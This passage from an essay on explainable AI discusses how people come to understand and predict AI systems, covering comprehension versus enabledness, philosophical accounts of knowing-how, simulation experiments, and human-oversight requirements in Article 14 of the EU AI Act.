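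In the income example, a deeply enabled explainee would ask for a counterfactual to find out how someone could get a different output, and would ask for a *ceteris paribus* explanation to find out whether longer hours alone would be enough. If the system were down, she could work out a good answer from what she remembers.

Participants can score well on a test without deep enabledness. Someone who has memorised "major gain, over; never married, under" will do well until a never-married person with a major gain comes up. Someone who guesses may get seven cases out of ten right, but is very unlikely to get seventy out of a hundred. A high score may also depend on a tool, as it probably did for the people who correctly answered 92% of questions about a diabetes model with SimXAI open. Researchers can rule out these explanations by varying the cases, using more of them, and removing or replacing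 the tool.

The marks of deep enabledness do not always occur together. Buschmeier and colleagues mention memorisation as a way to become independent of resources, but hold that rote learning cannot produce deep enabledness. These claims are compatible because someone who has learned a decision tree by heart needs no printout, but may not know what to do once the developers retrain the classifier. Conversely, a programmer who gets excellent results from any chatbot is flexible and adaptive but not independent. The four-field model has no rule for weighing one mark against another.

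### Why flexible skill might need comprehension

The main argument that the deepest enabledness needs comprehension can be set out in four steps:

1. A deeply enabled person can choose suitable means in unfamiliar situations.
2. Choosing suitable means, or putting a useful question to a search engine or chatbot, takes some conceptual knowledge of the problem.
3. Conceptual knowledge of the problem is comprehension.
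4. So nobody can reach the deepest enabledness without any comprehension.

This modest conclusion is plausible for many tasks. A person who has never heard of a stopping condition will struggle to ask a chatbot why a loop runs forever. But Buschmeier and colleagues make a much stronger claim, that "deep enabledness requires deep comprehension". The four steps do not support this claim, because the person needs only a rough idea of what a loop does, not the theory of algorithms, to ask the chatbot a good question.

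Buschmeier and colleagues also expect comprehension and enabledness to change together, but two things can grow together without either requiring the other. They also point out that comprehension becomes observable only through abilities. If anything, this would show that researchers need enabledness to detect comprehension, but the argument depends on the reverse.

Last, they consider evidence that comprehension and enabledness share neural representations, citing Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod's work on how people produce and understand utterances. Understanding the sentence "I am reading" differs from being able to explain why the speaker chose the progressive, and only the explanation counts as comprehension in the four-field model. The shared representations therefore have little bearing on whether skilled speakers need explicit knowledge of grammar.

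### Native speakers, bilinguals and a borrowed script

Native speakers of English are the clearest counterexample to the strong claim. They use the present progressive correctly in sentences nobody has said before, without a grammar book, and many cannot say why they chose it. They have every mark of deep enabledness. Buschmeier and colleagues use them to illustrate deep enabledness with shallow comprehension, but end the same discussion by denying that any real-life case combines shallow comprehension with "intermediate-to-deep" enabledness.

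Restricting the claim to skills that people acquire from explanations removes the counterexample, but the claim then covers only what people need to reach deep enabledness by that route, not what deep enabledness requires in general. Alternatively, one could credit native speakers with implicit comprehension of grammar. Buschmeier and colleagues do allow for implicit conceptual knowledge when they discuss learners whose gestures contain the solution to a problem they cannot solve. But if that counts as comprehension, it is hard to imagine a flexible skill without it, and the claim rules out almost nothing.

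The other hard cases illustrate three trajectories that Buschmeier and colleagues draw for how comprehension may change as enabledness grows.

In the first trajectory, comprehension rises and then falls while enabledness deepens, as can happen when a skill becomes automatic. For example, when people speak two languages very well and both become dominant, the rules for switching between them become automatic, and speakers are no longer aware of them. They take their cues from the social situation and their conversation partner's fluency. If their comprehension of the rules has faded while their skill has improved, they don't need much comprehension to keep the skill, though they may still have needed it to acquire the skill. The argument omits this distinction, and the bilinguals are evidence only against needing much comprehension to keep a skill.

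In the second trajectory, comprehension stays level while enabledness grows, because the person combines several outside resources. For example, a user who cannot program runs a script with ready-made commands. Buschmeier and colleagues hold that such a user can progress only so far without further explanation. This is probably right for someone who faces an unfamiliar error message alone. But their reason is that deep enabledness requires deep comprehension, which is the claim the example should help to test. A user with a colleague or chatbot who can repair any script might keep succeeding in new contexts. Whether that would make the user deeply enabled, or only the user and the helper together, depends on how much independence matters.

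The third trajectory is stepwise. A learner of English gets better at filling in missing auxiliaries and "-ing" endings, and comprehends the tense only later, after further explanations. This fits the idea that the two kinds of understanding support each other. It also means that comprehension is not a precondition for every gain in enabledness.

The trajectories are illustrations and contain no measurements, so the case for dependence rests on the four steps. Part of it is true by definition. Buschmeier and colleagues exclude rote learning because deep enabledness "as we have defined it" includes flexible use in different contexts, and a fixed routine cannot meet that definition, whatever the facts about human learning. But the claim that flexible choice takes conceptual knowledge is a claim about people that could be false. Researchers could test it by training people on a classifier's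 outputs for many hours without explanations, giving them unfamiliar tasks, and then asking for their reasons. People who did well on the tasks but could not give correct reasons would count against it.

### Knowing how and knowing that

Philosophers have argued about the same dependence since the 1940s. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle attacked the view that people act intelligently by first considering the relevant facts or rules and then applying them. People can also consider rules well or badly, for instance by picking one that doesn't apply. If doing this well required first considering another rule, the process would never end, so people must at some point act intelligently without considering a rule first. One of Ryle's examples is the wit who makes good jokes but cannot state any principles for making them.

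This regress challenges the claim that choosing suitable means requires conceptual knowledge. People also have to choose which piece of their conceptual knowledge to use, and inert knowledge shows that they can fail to do so. Some choices must therefore be made without prior comprehension. But Ryle's argument does not show that people could manage without any comprehension at all, so it does not refute the modest conclusion.

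Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in "Knowing How" (2001) that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On their account, a woman knows how to ride a bicycle if she knows of some way of riding that it is a way for her to ride, and if she thinks of it practically, as riders do. They answer the regress by denying that people must consider a fact before acting on it. Someone who turns a doorknob acts on the knowledge that this opens the door, without saying so to himself.

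If Stanley and Williamson are right, all enabledness involves knowledge of facts. This would not prove the dependence claim, because people must be able to put comprehension into words, and the cyclist may be unable to describe how she rides beyond "like this". The native speaker could have all the factual knowledge that Stanley and Williamson require and still have only shallow comprehension.

In "Understanding Why" (2016), Alison Hills argues that people who understand why something is so can follow an explanation of it, give one in their own words, and draw the right conclusion in a similar case where the reason is slightly different. By this standard, an explainee who has merely heard that the classifier placed a woman in the under-$50,000 group because she had no investment gains may know why it did so without understanding why. To understand, the explainee would also have to work out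 what follows for someone with a small gain. So deep comprehension seems to require some enabledness. This is easier to defend than the claim that deep enabledness requires deep comprehension.

Philosophers also disagree about whether practical understanding is just the ability to do something. Stuart (2025), in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, argues that ability alone is not enough. People with perfect eyesight see more than others without understanding more. A radiologist who can find tumours in X-ray images does understand something, because she learned to do it through practice and has some control over how she does it. Stuart therefore identifies practical understanding with skills that let a person manipulate a system robustly and successfully to achieve their goals, provided that the person deserves credit for acquiring them.

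Stuart rejects fellow philosopher John Bengson's view that practical understanding is an intellectual grasp of a method. He cites a four-year study of ecologists, which found that researchers often developed their skills before anyone had made the methods explicit. He argues that new methods generally have to arise this way, because someone must master them by experiment before anyone can describe the steps. The ecologists are better evidence about deep enabledness than native speakers are, since their work is complex and they learned it as adults. But they were trained scientists who knew a great deal about their subject, so their case is also compatible with the modest claim that some comprehension is necessary.

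For Stuart, a skill is more developed if it is more robust to changes in the environment and leads to more successful or better actions. This is close to flexibility and adaptivity, and it can be measured. The condition about credit matters less for testing, because an explainee who grasps a simple classifier at a glance deserves little credit but will predict its outputs as well as one who worked hard to understand it.

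### Do harder simulation tests reach depth?

Baer and colleagues call it a "minimal requirement" that explanations help people predict a model's decisions. In forward simulation, participants only have to choose an output, usually from two options. In the variant of counterfactual simulation where they change the case themselves, they must also decide which attribute to alter and by how much. This looks more like a flexible choice of means.

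*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), from the group behind CoAX, compared the two tests with the same people. The researchers trained a small neural network to classify wines or mushrooms from six attributes. Some participants saw *weights*, which they could multiply by the attributes' values and add up; the sign of the total gave the output. Others saw *rules* as a decision tree, and others saw sometimes weights and sometimes rules. Each explanation applied to all cases rather than to a single prediction, but it only approximated the network. The researchers chose cases so that the explanation and the network agreed 90% of the time.

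In a preliminary study, 24 students thought aloud while they worked. The main study had 340 online participants, after the researchers excluded another 300 who failed a check on whether they could read the interface and the explanations. Each participant did 40 forward trials, with feedback on the network's output, followed by 40 counterfactual trials. They could see the explanation in only some of the trials.

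In forward simulation, people who had learned from rules depended on having them in view. On mushrooms they were right 78.7% of the time with the tree and 63.9% without it, and on wine 74.8% and 63.9%. People who had learned from weights did not differ significantly between the two conditions. Bin Rawshan and colleagues infer that weights are easier to internalise than rules. The wine results support this, since the weights group scored 72.3% without the explanation. On mushrooms, however, the weights group scored only 65.6% even with the explanation in view, so the lack of a significant difference may simply mean that the explanation had helped little in the first place.

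Scores in counterfactual simulation were much lower. On wine, people given weights switched the network's output in 43.6% of trials, and people given rules did so in 26.8%. On mushrooms, scores did not differ significantly between the types of explanation. Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that counterfactual tasks are inherently harder because people have to reason backwards.

The students' comments make this plausible. One of them noticed that the total for a mushroom was 290 and the weight for height was 90. Since 290 divided by 90 is a little over three, he considered reducing the height by four, which would make the total negative. Choosing such a change requires a plan, whereas a forward prediction requires only the sign of the total. The students could not do this calculation without seeing the weights.

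However, the scores alone do not show how much harder the counterfactual task is. A person who guesses gets half of the forward trials right. In the counterfactual task, a person who guesses has to choose among six attributes and a range of values for each, and may switch the output far less than half the time. A score of 43.6% in the counterfactual task could therefore reflect more understanding than a score of 63.9% in the forward task. To compare the scores, researchers would need to know how often random changes succeed. The order of the tasks also complicates the comparison, because participants always did the counterfactual trials after 40 other trials, which gave them practice but may also have tired them.

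The counterfactual score also depends on how accurate the explanation is. A participant who followed the decision tree and moved an attribute just past its threshold would fail if the network's threshold was slightly further on. This probably happened often. In the researchers' computer simulations of participants, larger changes succeeded more often, and crossing the tree's thresholds worked very badly on wine. Some of the low scores may therefore belong to people who understood the explanation but could not know where it was inaccurate.

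One advantage of counterfactual trials as a test of depth is that routine responses do badly in them, whereas a single memorised rule can be right much of the time in a forward test. Some students repeated a change from an earlier trial. According to the computer model, participants with rules did this in about 43% of trials, and it was the least successful strategy.

Even so, the counterfactual trials cover only part of deep enabledness. Their cases came from the same dataset as before, and participants always changed the output with the same six sliders. Success in these trials would still show more than success in the Bielefeld final test, whose cases closely resembled those participants had studied. To test deep enabledness more fully, researchers could change the resources as well as the cases, as Buschmeier and colleagues propose. For example, people who had learned about a classifier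 from its decision tree might have to find a group of applicants it treats unfairly, using only its outputs.

### Grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero

A study of chess players comes closer to such a test. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's internal representations for concepts that seemed to be missing from human games. They then tried to teach some of these concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

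The grandmasters first solved puzzles, with four positions per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's choices for the same positions, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to or described the concepts in words.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
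| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because with a total gain of eleven puzzles spread over eight improvements and two declines, it must be at least about 0.3. The gain would still be statistically significant, but much less clearly so.

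One of the puzzles shows what the players had to learn. The grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked a black pawn into advancing, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the black king's position just enough for White to give up the queen several moves later and still be better off. Copying these moves would not solve a different position, so success on new puzzles suggests that the players had learned something more general.

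It is less certain what the players learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to look for counterintuitive moves, and that the puzzles varied in difficulty. The researchers could have addressed the first problem with a comparison they had already used on programs. Before involving the grandmasters, they trained weaker versions of AlphaZero on either examples of a concept or random positions from AlphaZero's games, and the examples of the concept helped more. A comparable group of players who studied AlphaZero's moves in random positions would have shown whether the concepts mattered for people too, although there are very few world champions to recruit.

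The study measures skill that people learned from a model, not how well they can predict the model. Players were looking for the best move in each puzzle, and AlphaZero's move counted as the answer because AlphaZero plays better than they do. This scoring resembles forward simulation, but a player could have improved without forming any opinion about how AlphaZero works. Likewise, an explainee could learn from the income classifier to judge incomes better without forming any opinion about how it works.

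The result still bears on the dependence argument. Schut and colleagues found it hard to put the concepts into words, or to say exactly what the positions for one concept had in common. If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they learned to apply them in new situations before anyone could explain them well in words. But the grandmasters could explain many of the individual moves, and they had a lifetime of chess knowledge to draw on. So the study, like the case of the ecologists, is evidence against the need for deep comprehension of the particular skill, but not against the need for any comprehension at all.

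### When a program does the predicting

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly have programs take the simulation tests instead. One of the two kinds of program imitates human thinking, like the computer model in *Rules or Weights?*. After Bin Rawshan and colleagues had fitted this model to each participant's answers, its average scores were typically within 2 percentage points of people's in forward simulation and off by about 5.5 points in counterfactual simulation, where choosing the means matters more. The researchers recommend the model for forming hypotheses but insist that studies with people remain necessary.

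More often, the predictor is a general-purpose language model not fitted to human behaviour. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, a language model predicted how three other models would answer questions about a text. Its predictions improved most, by 18 to 24 percentage points, when it could read the step-by-step reasoning behind a model's answer to a different question about the same text. Sentences that had strongly influenced that earlier answer improved them by 10 to 17 points, while single influential words made almost no difference.

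Much of this improvement had little to do with understanding a particular model. Reasoning from Llama, one of the three models, raised accuracy by 24 points when the predictor predicted Llama and by 18 points on average when it predicted the other two. In one case, the reasoning included the fact that the text never mentions the office the question was about. That fact helps anyone answer the question, so it also helps predict any model that answers correctly. The same problem arises when people's knowledge of incomes makes them appear to understand a classifier.

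A second test in the same study resembles removing the explanation. The researchers trained a small model on another model's answers, with or without its explanations, and then tested the small model without them. Only step-by-step reasoning improved the small model consistently. For explanations that named influential sentences or words, the two tests gave different results about where the explanations helped most, although the comparison for each type used only six pairs of scores. An explanation can evidently help a program while it is available but have little effect after training, when it is removed, as happens with some explanations given to people.

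Results also vary with the program that makes the predictions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used five language models of different strengths to predict how a model would behave if its input changed. Explanations from models trained to explain themselves helped the weak predictors and misled the strong ones, because the explanations were specific and confident but often wrong. The same explanation would count as useful or harmful depending on the predictor, and the scores do not show which predictor most resembles a loan applicant or a doctor. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can also bypass the explanation. If a program can already predict the answer from the case alone, a good explanation will look useless.

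A program's success shows that an explanation contains usable information, but not that a person would find that information, remember it the next day, or think of using it on a new problem. Those abilities separate deep enabledness from shallow. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* takes a more careful approach by giving people and language models the same task, which lets researchers check whether the same explanations help both. Even close agreement would apply only to that task. And even if people and programs predicted equally well with an explanation in view, researchers would still have to test the people without it to learn what they could do on their own.

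## Understanding as a set of abilities, and other ways of dividing it

The main alternative to the four-field model describes understanding entirely by what people can do. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, list six abilities that a person may have with regard to an AI system, such as predicting its outputs or changing them. They do not claim that understanding is nothing more than these abilities. They want a concept that researchers in XAI can work with, and they set four criteria for it:

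- *Interdisciplinary motivation.* The concept should make sense in all the fields that contribute to XAI, from computer science to law. Philosophers, psychologists and education researchers already describe understanding partly through abilities.
- *Versatility.* It should fit the needs of different people. A rejected job applicant has to understand one decision, and a developer has to understand the code behind all of them.
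- *Operationalizability.* Researchers should be able to measure it through behaviour.
- *A link to desiderata.* It should show how understanding contributes to goals such as fairness and accountability. Sometimes people only need to find out whether a system meets such a goal, and sometimes they need to make it do so.

The criterion of operationalizability almost guarantees that an account based on abilities will be preferred, because researchers can observe only behaviour. An account that locates understanding in the mind will do worse on this criterion even if it is true. The four-field model has this difficulty with comprehension, which nobody can observe on its own.

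### Six abilities in a hiring system

Speith and colleagues illustrate the abilities with an AI system that ranks job applicants by their résumés and test results. A hiring manager uses the ranking to decide whom to interview. One applicant is a woman named April.

*Recognizing* means knowing what a piece of information stands for. The manager recognizes that the system has ranked April in tenth place, and can follow the system's recommendations without knowing anything else about it. A layperson may lack even this ability when shown a correlation matrix or a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that influenced an output.

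*Assessing* means judging when an output, or some other aspect of the system, is inadequate or too likely to be inadequate. General knowledge is sometimes enough, since anyone can tell that a classifier is wrong when it labels a person as a gorilla. Unfairness is harder to detect. April, for example, cannot tell from a rejection alone whether her sex counted against her.

A person capable of *predicting* can say roughly what the system will do with a given input. In the example, a job consultant predicts from experience that the system will rank April highly, and encourages her to apply. Predicting does not necessarily require knowing causes, because people can learn to predict a system by observing enough of its inputs and outputs.

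*Intervening* means acting on the system to achieve a goal. April might add information to her application that she knows influences the decision, while a developer might change how the system processes applications. Both have to reason backwards from the result they want, so they usually need to know which variables to change.

*Explaining* means stating what caused an output or describing how the system's parts work together. If the system is a decision tree, the manager can partly explain April's rank by pointing to her education. A complete explanation would describe all the questions in the tree and how they connect.

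*Designing* means specifying which components a system needs and how they must work together to meet requirements such as accuracy and fairness. Training a neural network does not count, because the developer has not specified how the finished network works.

Speith and colleagues arrange the abilities in a pyramid, with recognizing at the bottom and designing at the top. Intervening and explaining share a level. April may know how to improve her rank without being able to put that knowledge into words, and the manager may be able to explain the rank without the technical skill to change the system. The difference between intervening and explaining is close to the distinction between enabledness and comprehension, although Speith and colleagues arrived at it in a different way.

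The abilities only tend to follow this order. Someone who can explain how the system arrived at a ranking may know too little about the job to assess whether the ranking is any good. The top of the pyramid is also less clear than it looks, because Speith and colleagues hold that a complete explanation of a system is essentially a design for it. That is true of a written explanation, but a student who has memorised every branch of one decision tree can explain it completely and still be unable to design a fairer one.

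### Tests for each ability

Researchers seldom study recognizing for its own sake. They usually choose participants who already know the format of the explanations, or teach it to them first. Some studies also check that participants can read the explanations, as *Rules or Weights?* did.

As a test of assessing, Speith and colleagues cite an experiment in which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin had people use LIME's explanations to choose between classifiers. Ribeiro and colleagues also had people work out why a classifier failed, which tests explaining, and improve a classifier, which tests intervening. In a 2014 study of decision trees, Piltaver and colleagues tested predicting by having participants work out a tree's output for a given case, and intervening by asking which attribute values would have to change for the tree to classify a case differently.

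Under this division, the two variants of counterfactual simulation measure different abilities. Giving the output for an edited case measures predicting, while finding an edit that changes the output measures intervening. An explanation method could do well on one task and badly on the other, so a paper that reports only "counterfactual simulation" does not show which ability its participants had.

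Designing, the highest level of the pyramid, is usually too difficult to test in a study, and Speith and colleagues know of no experiment that does so. They mention a project in which researchers reverse-engineered part of a neural network and tried to rebuild it by setting the connections between its neurons by hand. In principle, a study could use this as a task.

### Who needs which ability

The list is useful mainly because it lets people state what a particular person has to understand. To find out whether her rejection was fair, April has to assess whether attributes such as her sex influenced it. Sam, an external auditor, must assess statistical properties of the system's outputs for all applicants and predict whether the outputs will continue to meet the chosen standard of fairness. If they stop meeting it, a developer must intervene. None of these people needs all six abilities,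 and Speith and colleagues advise against aiming for the top of the pyramid when a lower level is enough.

The list also leads to a less demanding view of agency than the four-field model does. Speith and colleagues take the term from the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, who defines agency as being able to navigate a system of rules to achieve one's goals. By their account, April has agency if she can predict whether she will get an interview and, if rejected, change her application so that she succeeds next time. A counterfactual explanation that names a qualification she could realistically obtain might be enough. In the four-field model she would also need deep comprehension, which seems unnecessary for a single application.

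To hold the company accountable, April needs more than a list of the attributes that influenced her rank. She may learn that a gap in her employment lowered it and still not know why a gap should matter. The manager then has to justify using this criterion, which information about how the system works cannot do.

### Can people understand without the abilities?

Speith and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that understanding does not require the abilities. The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that abilities more plausibly result from a system's interpretability than constitute it, and the same may hold for understanding. For example, a manager who speaks little English might fully understand April's rank but be unable to explain it to her.

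They reply that a concept can be useful without capturing everything about understanding, and that many goals require the ability itself. For example, April gains nothing from a manager who understands why she was rejected but cannot explain it.

The reply works when the question is whether someone can do a job, but less well when researchers are evaluating explanations. If participants with little English do badly at explaining a classifier, the researchers may conclude that the explanations taught them nothing, even if the participants learned a great deal. Researchers can reduce this risk by testing the same knowledge in more than one way, for instance by also asking people to choose between several accounts of how the classifier works.

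### Parrots, lucky guesses and good intuition

The opposite objection is that people can show the abilities without understanding. Someone may repeat an explanation word for word without grasping it, or guess correctly what a system with few possible outputs will do. Speith and colleagues reply that parroting does not count as explaining, nor lucky guessing as predicting. Researchers can detect both by asking people to rephrase the explanation or predict a range of counterfactual cases.

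The first half of this reply risks being circular. If explaining differs from parroting only in that the speaker understands, then the account uses understanding to define the ability that was supposed to describe it. The proposed tests avoid this problem because they describe the difference as something people do. But researchers must also decide which tools participants may use, because a person with a chatbot could reformulate any explanation on request.

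Neither test rules out intuition, because intuition is neither luck nor repetition. As with the income classifier, a consultant who knows what employers value can predict many of the hiring system's rankings without having heard of it. She can also predict counterfactual cases, such as that April would rank higher with another degree. According to Speith and colleagues, a person has the ability to predict a system if they can reliably anticipate roughly what it will do. The consultant meets this definition without knowing anything about the system.

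Their own consultant may be such a person, since they do not say whether the consultant predicts from experience with the system or with the job market. Requiring people to predict the system's mistakes and oddities as well can repair the account. Reliable prediction is then no longer enough, and the definition of the ability has to include the range of cases tested.

### Is it futile to define understanding?

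Krishnan also doubts that such terms are worth defining. According to Pedeferri's (2021) summary of Krishnan's article *Against Interpretability*, she finds "interpretability" and related words poorly defined and regards them as means to other ends. She therefore thinks researchers should focus on those ends, such as fairness, and remain open to other ways of achieving them. She also points out that a causal account of an output does not justify it. A person asked for the reasons behind an answer, for example, does not describe how their neurons fired.

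Speith and colleagues give two reasons for defining understanding anyway. Different goals often require the same ability, so a list of abilities shows what the goals have in common. A separate concept of understanding also makes it possible to ask how explanations contribute to a goal. For example, explanations may increase people's trust in a system, but this is desirable only if people can assess whether the system deserves it.

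Each side is right about some goals. No one needs to understand how the system works for Sam to compare how often it recommends men and women, and explanations might even distract him from this simple check. Human oversight is different because part of the goal is that a person can notice errors and do something about them, and no statistical test of the system can replace that ability.

The disagreement is also smaller than it appears. As Pedeferri notes, Krishnan writes that she does not make "a decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts". Speith and colleagues concede that their position may be close to hers, since they identify what people need to know for a given goal rather than what understanding is. They keep the word "understanding" mainly because everyone in XAI uses it. That is a modest reason, and the list of abilities would be just as useful without the word.

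### Functional and structural mental models

Mindlin and colleagues used another division, between two kinds of mental model, to define what their experiment measured. Mental models are the internal pictures people have of how a system behaves or works. *Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes *functional* models, which let people use a system, from *structural* ones, which include how and why it works. Someone with only a functional model of a computer can write a letter on it, but may not know what to do when it does not start.

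Mindlin and colleagues, who cite a later paper by Kulesza's group, liken structural understanding to comprehension and functional understanding to enabledness. They measured only functional understanding. They suggest that the final score reflects deep enabledness, which is hard to reconcile with Kulesza and colleagues' description of functional models as shallow and structural ones as deep. The suggestion makes sense only if functional understanding can be either shallow or deep, which the four-field model allows but the division into functional and structural models does not.

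Kulesza and colleagues tested whether ordinary users benefit from structural knowledge. Their 62 participants used AuPair, an internet radio that selected songs and that listeners could correct, for instance by telling it to prefer garage rock. All had a 15-minute tutorial on the controls, and about half had another 15 minutes on how the system worked, such as how it used the words in descriptions of artists to decide which artists were similar.

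Participants then answered six questions about what to do in a given situation. One asked which of four actions would best make a station play more music by artists similar to the Beatles. The researchers scored the answers as follows:

soundness = Σ (correctness × confidence)

An answer's score is its correctness multiplied by its confidence. Correctness is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Confidence runs from 1 to 4, depending on how many of the options the person could rule out. Someone with five right answers at full confidence and one wrong answer at the lowest confidence scores 5 × 4 − 1 = 19, out of a possible 24. A confident wrong answer lowers the score more than a hesitant one, which suits a measure of how sound a mental model is.

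The group with the longer tutorial scored higher immediately afterwards (p = .004) and again five days later (p < .001), and neither group's average changed significantly in between. The experiments on learned understanding had no such delayed test. Participants used the radio during those five days and answered the same questions twice, so the test did not measure memory alone. Practice alone did not let the other group catch up, though its members became more confident that they understood the system.

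The questions ask which action achieves a goal, which Speith and colleagues call intervening. A person could answer them without knowing why the action works, so they do not test structural knowledge directly. Kulesza and colleagues therefore taught people how the system works and measured how well they could steer it. Their result is good evidence that structural knowledge can improve functional understanding, but it does not show how well participants could have described the system.

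Sounder mental models also did not make people happier with their playlists. Participants whose models improved most over the five days were more likely to find adjusting the radio worth the effort, but this improvement accounted for only 7% of the variation in their answers.

### Situation awareness and Bloom's levels

Specialists in human factors, who study how people work with machines, need a concept for people who supervise a running system. Mica Endsley's 1995 theory of *situation awareness* has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen in the near future. Suppose the hiring manager perceives that six applicants have unusually low ranks today. She comprehends that all six have foreign degrees and that the system has probably misread them. She then projects that tomorrow's applicants with foreign degrees will also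 rank too low.

Speith and colleagues relate perception to recognizing, comprehension partly to assessing, and projection to predicting. The match is imperfect because situation awareness concerns the present moment. A manager who knows the system thoroughly may overlook the six applicants because she is tired, while a new colleague who knows little about it may notice them at once. Endsley's "comprehension" also differs from comprehension in the four-field model, since the manager could grasp the situation without being able to put it into words.

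Speith and colleagues also compare their list with the revised Bloom's taxonomy, pairing remembering with recognizing, evaluating with assessing, and creating with designing. Evaluating is the fifth of the taxonomy's six levels, but assessing comes second in their list. The positions differ because both words cover easy and hard judgements. Noticing an absurd output takes very little understanding, but judging whether a system treats all applicants fairly may take more than predicting how it will treat one of them.

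### How the divisions line up

None of these divisions was made to fit intuition, learned understanding and deep enabledness, and the closest matches are loose.

| Division | Intuition | Learned understanding | Deep enabledness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speith and colleagues: six abilities | No level of its own, but it can help with assessing and predicting | Any ability gained from explanations; the Bielefeld score covers only predicting | Predicting and intervening in unfamiliar cases, and designing |
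| Kulesza and colleagues: functional and structural models | Neither, because it is a picture of the task and not of the system | Improvement in either model; the Bielefeld score covers only the functional one | A functional model that works in new situations, probably supported by a structural one |
| Endsley: perception, comprehension, projection | Background knowledge that helps people comprehend a situation | No equivalent, because the levels describe awareness at one moment | Projection in an unfamiliar situation |
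| Bloom's revised levels | What a student knows before the lesson | Progress from one level to the next | Applying knowledge to new problems, and creating |

Intuition does not fit any of the levels, because it is defined by where a judgement comes from, while the levels describe what a person can do. The nearest idea in the abilities account is "background knowledge", which covers everything a person knew before encountering the system. Speith and colleagues treat it as something that explanations must match, not as a form of understanding. In the hiring example, background knowledge matters most for assessing. A manager who sees an excellent surgeon ranked last for a surgeon's post can tell that something is wrong without knowing anything about the system.

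Learned understanding has a similar problem, since people can learn abilities at every level. The term describes how and when they acquired an ability, so it applies equally to a person who reaches the top of the pyramid through explanations and to one who only gets as far as recognizing.

Deep enabledness does not correspond to any single ability, because each ability can be shallow or deep. One person might predict the hiring system's outputs by a memorised rule, such as that applicants without a degree rank low, while another can predict what it will do with a type of qualification it has never processed. April's intervention is shallow if she copies a keyword from an internet forum into her application, and deep if she can work out for herself which changes would help with a different employer's system. Explaining is not part of enabledness, because it requires people to put their knowledge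 into words. A full description of someone's understanding therefore has to cover which abilities they have and how well those abilities carry over to new cases.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The choice between these accounts has practical consequences for companies that must ensure human oversight. Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, applies to systems the Act classifies as high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains the current wording. Providers must supply such a system in a way that enables the people who oversee it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

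- properly understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it so that they can detect and address anomalies
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a system's outputs (automation bias)
- interpret its outputs correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse an output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

These requirements do not apply yet. Article 14 was due to take effect for hiring systems on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it without changing its wording, partly because technical standards were late. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date is 2 December 2027 for systems in the areas listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment. For systems covered by the EU's product-safety laws, it is 2 August 2028. A hiring system already on the market by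 December 2027 will generally fall under the rules only if its design changes significantly after that. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

Speith and colleagues criticised the draft Act for appealing to "sufficient understanding" when different people need to understand different things. The phrase "properly understand" in the final text is no more precise, but the rest of the list is fairly easy to translate into abilities. Interpreting outputs requires recognizing and often assessing, while overriding them sensibly requires assessing. Knowing a system's limitations means being able to predict where it will fail.

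Two requirements fit the six abilities less well. Pressing a stop button counts as intervening under the Act, but it doesn't take the backward reasoning that Speith and colleagues associate with intervening. Awareness of automation bias is metacognitive knowledge, or knowledge about one's own thinking, which neither the six abilities nor the four-field model includes. Nothing in the Act's list requires overseers to explain or design the system.

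A company that takes understanding to mean a functional mental model might train the hiring manager to read the ranking and use the controls. If it followed Kulesza and colleagues, it would add a short lesson on how the system produces the ranking. A company that takes understanding to mean situation awareness might secretly introduce a fault during a normal working day and see whether she notices. To test for deep enabledness, it would have to introduce a kind of fault that her training did not cover.

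The forward simulation test from the Bielefeld experiment would be a poor choice for this purpose, because a manager could do well on it through intuition and still miss the system's errors, which she is there to catch. The share of correct final decisions can also mislead. Suppose the system is wrong about 10 of 100 applicants. A manager who always follows it makes 90 correct decisions and catches no errors. Another manager corrects 8 of the 10 errors but overrules the system in 9 of the 90 cases where it was right. She makes 8 + 81 = 89 correct decisions, one fewer than the first manager, although only she is exercising oversight. A useful test would therefore measure separately how many errors a person catches and how many correct outputs they overrule.

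Article 14 sets out what providers' systems must enable people to do, but it does not prescribe such a test. A separate article requires the companies that use the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence and training. The European Commission is responsible for guidelines on applying these requirements, and the guidelines could specify which abilities an overseer needs and how a company should check for them.

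## When predicting, explaining and feeling that one understands come apart

Someone who oversees a hiring system may predict its outputs well, explain them badly, and feel confident about both. If predicting, explaining and feeling that one understands are different states, some people should have one without the others. Prior knowledge can make all three appear together, so the best evidence comes from the experiment by Baer and colleagues, which used artificial curves that prior knowledge could not help people understand.

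### Curves, heatmaps and a hidden rule

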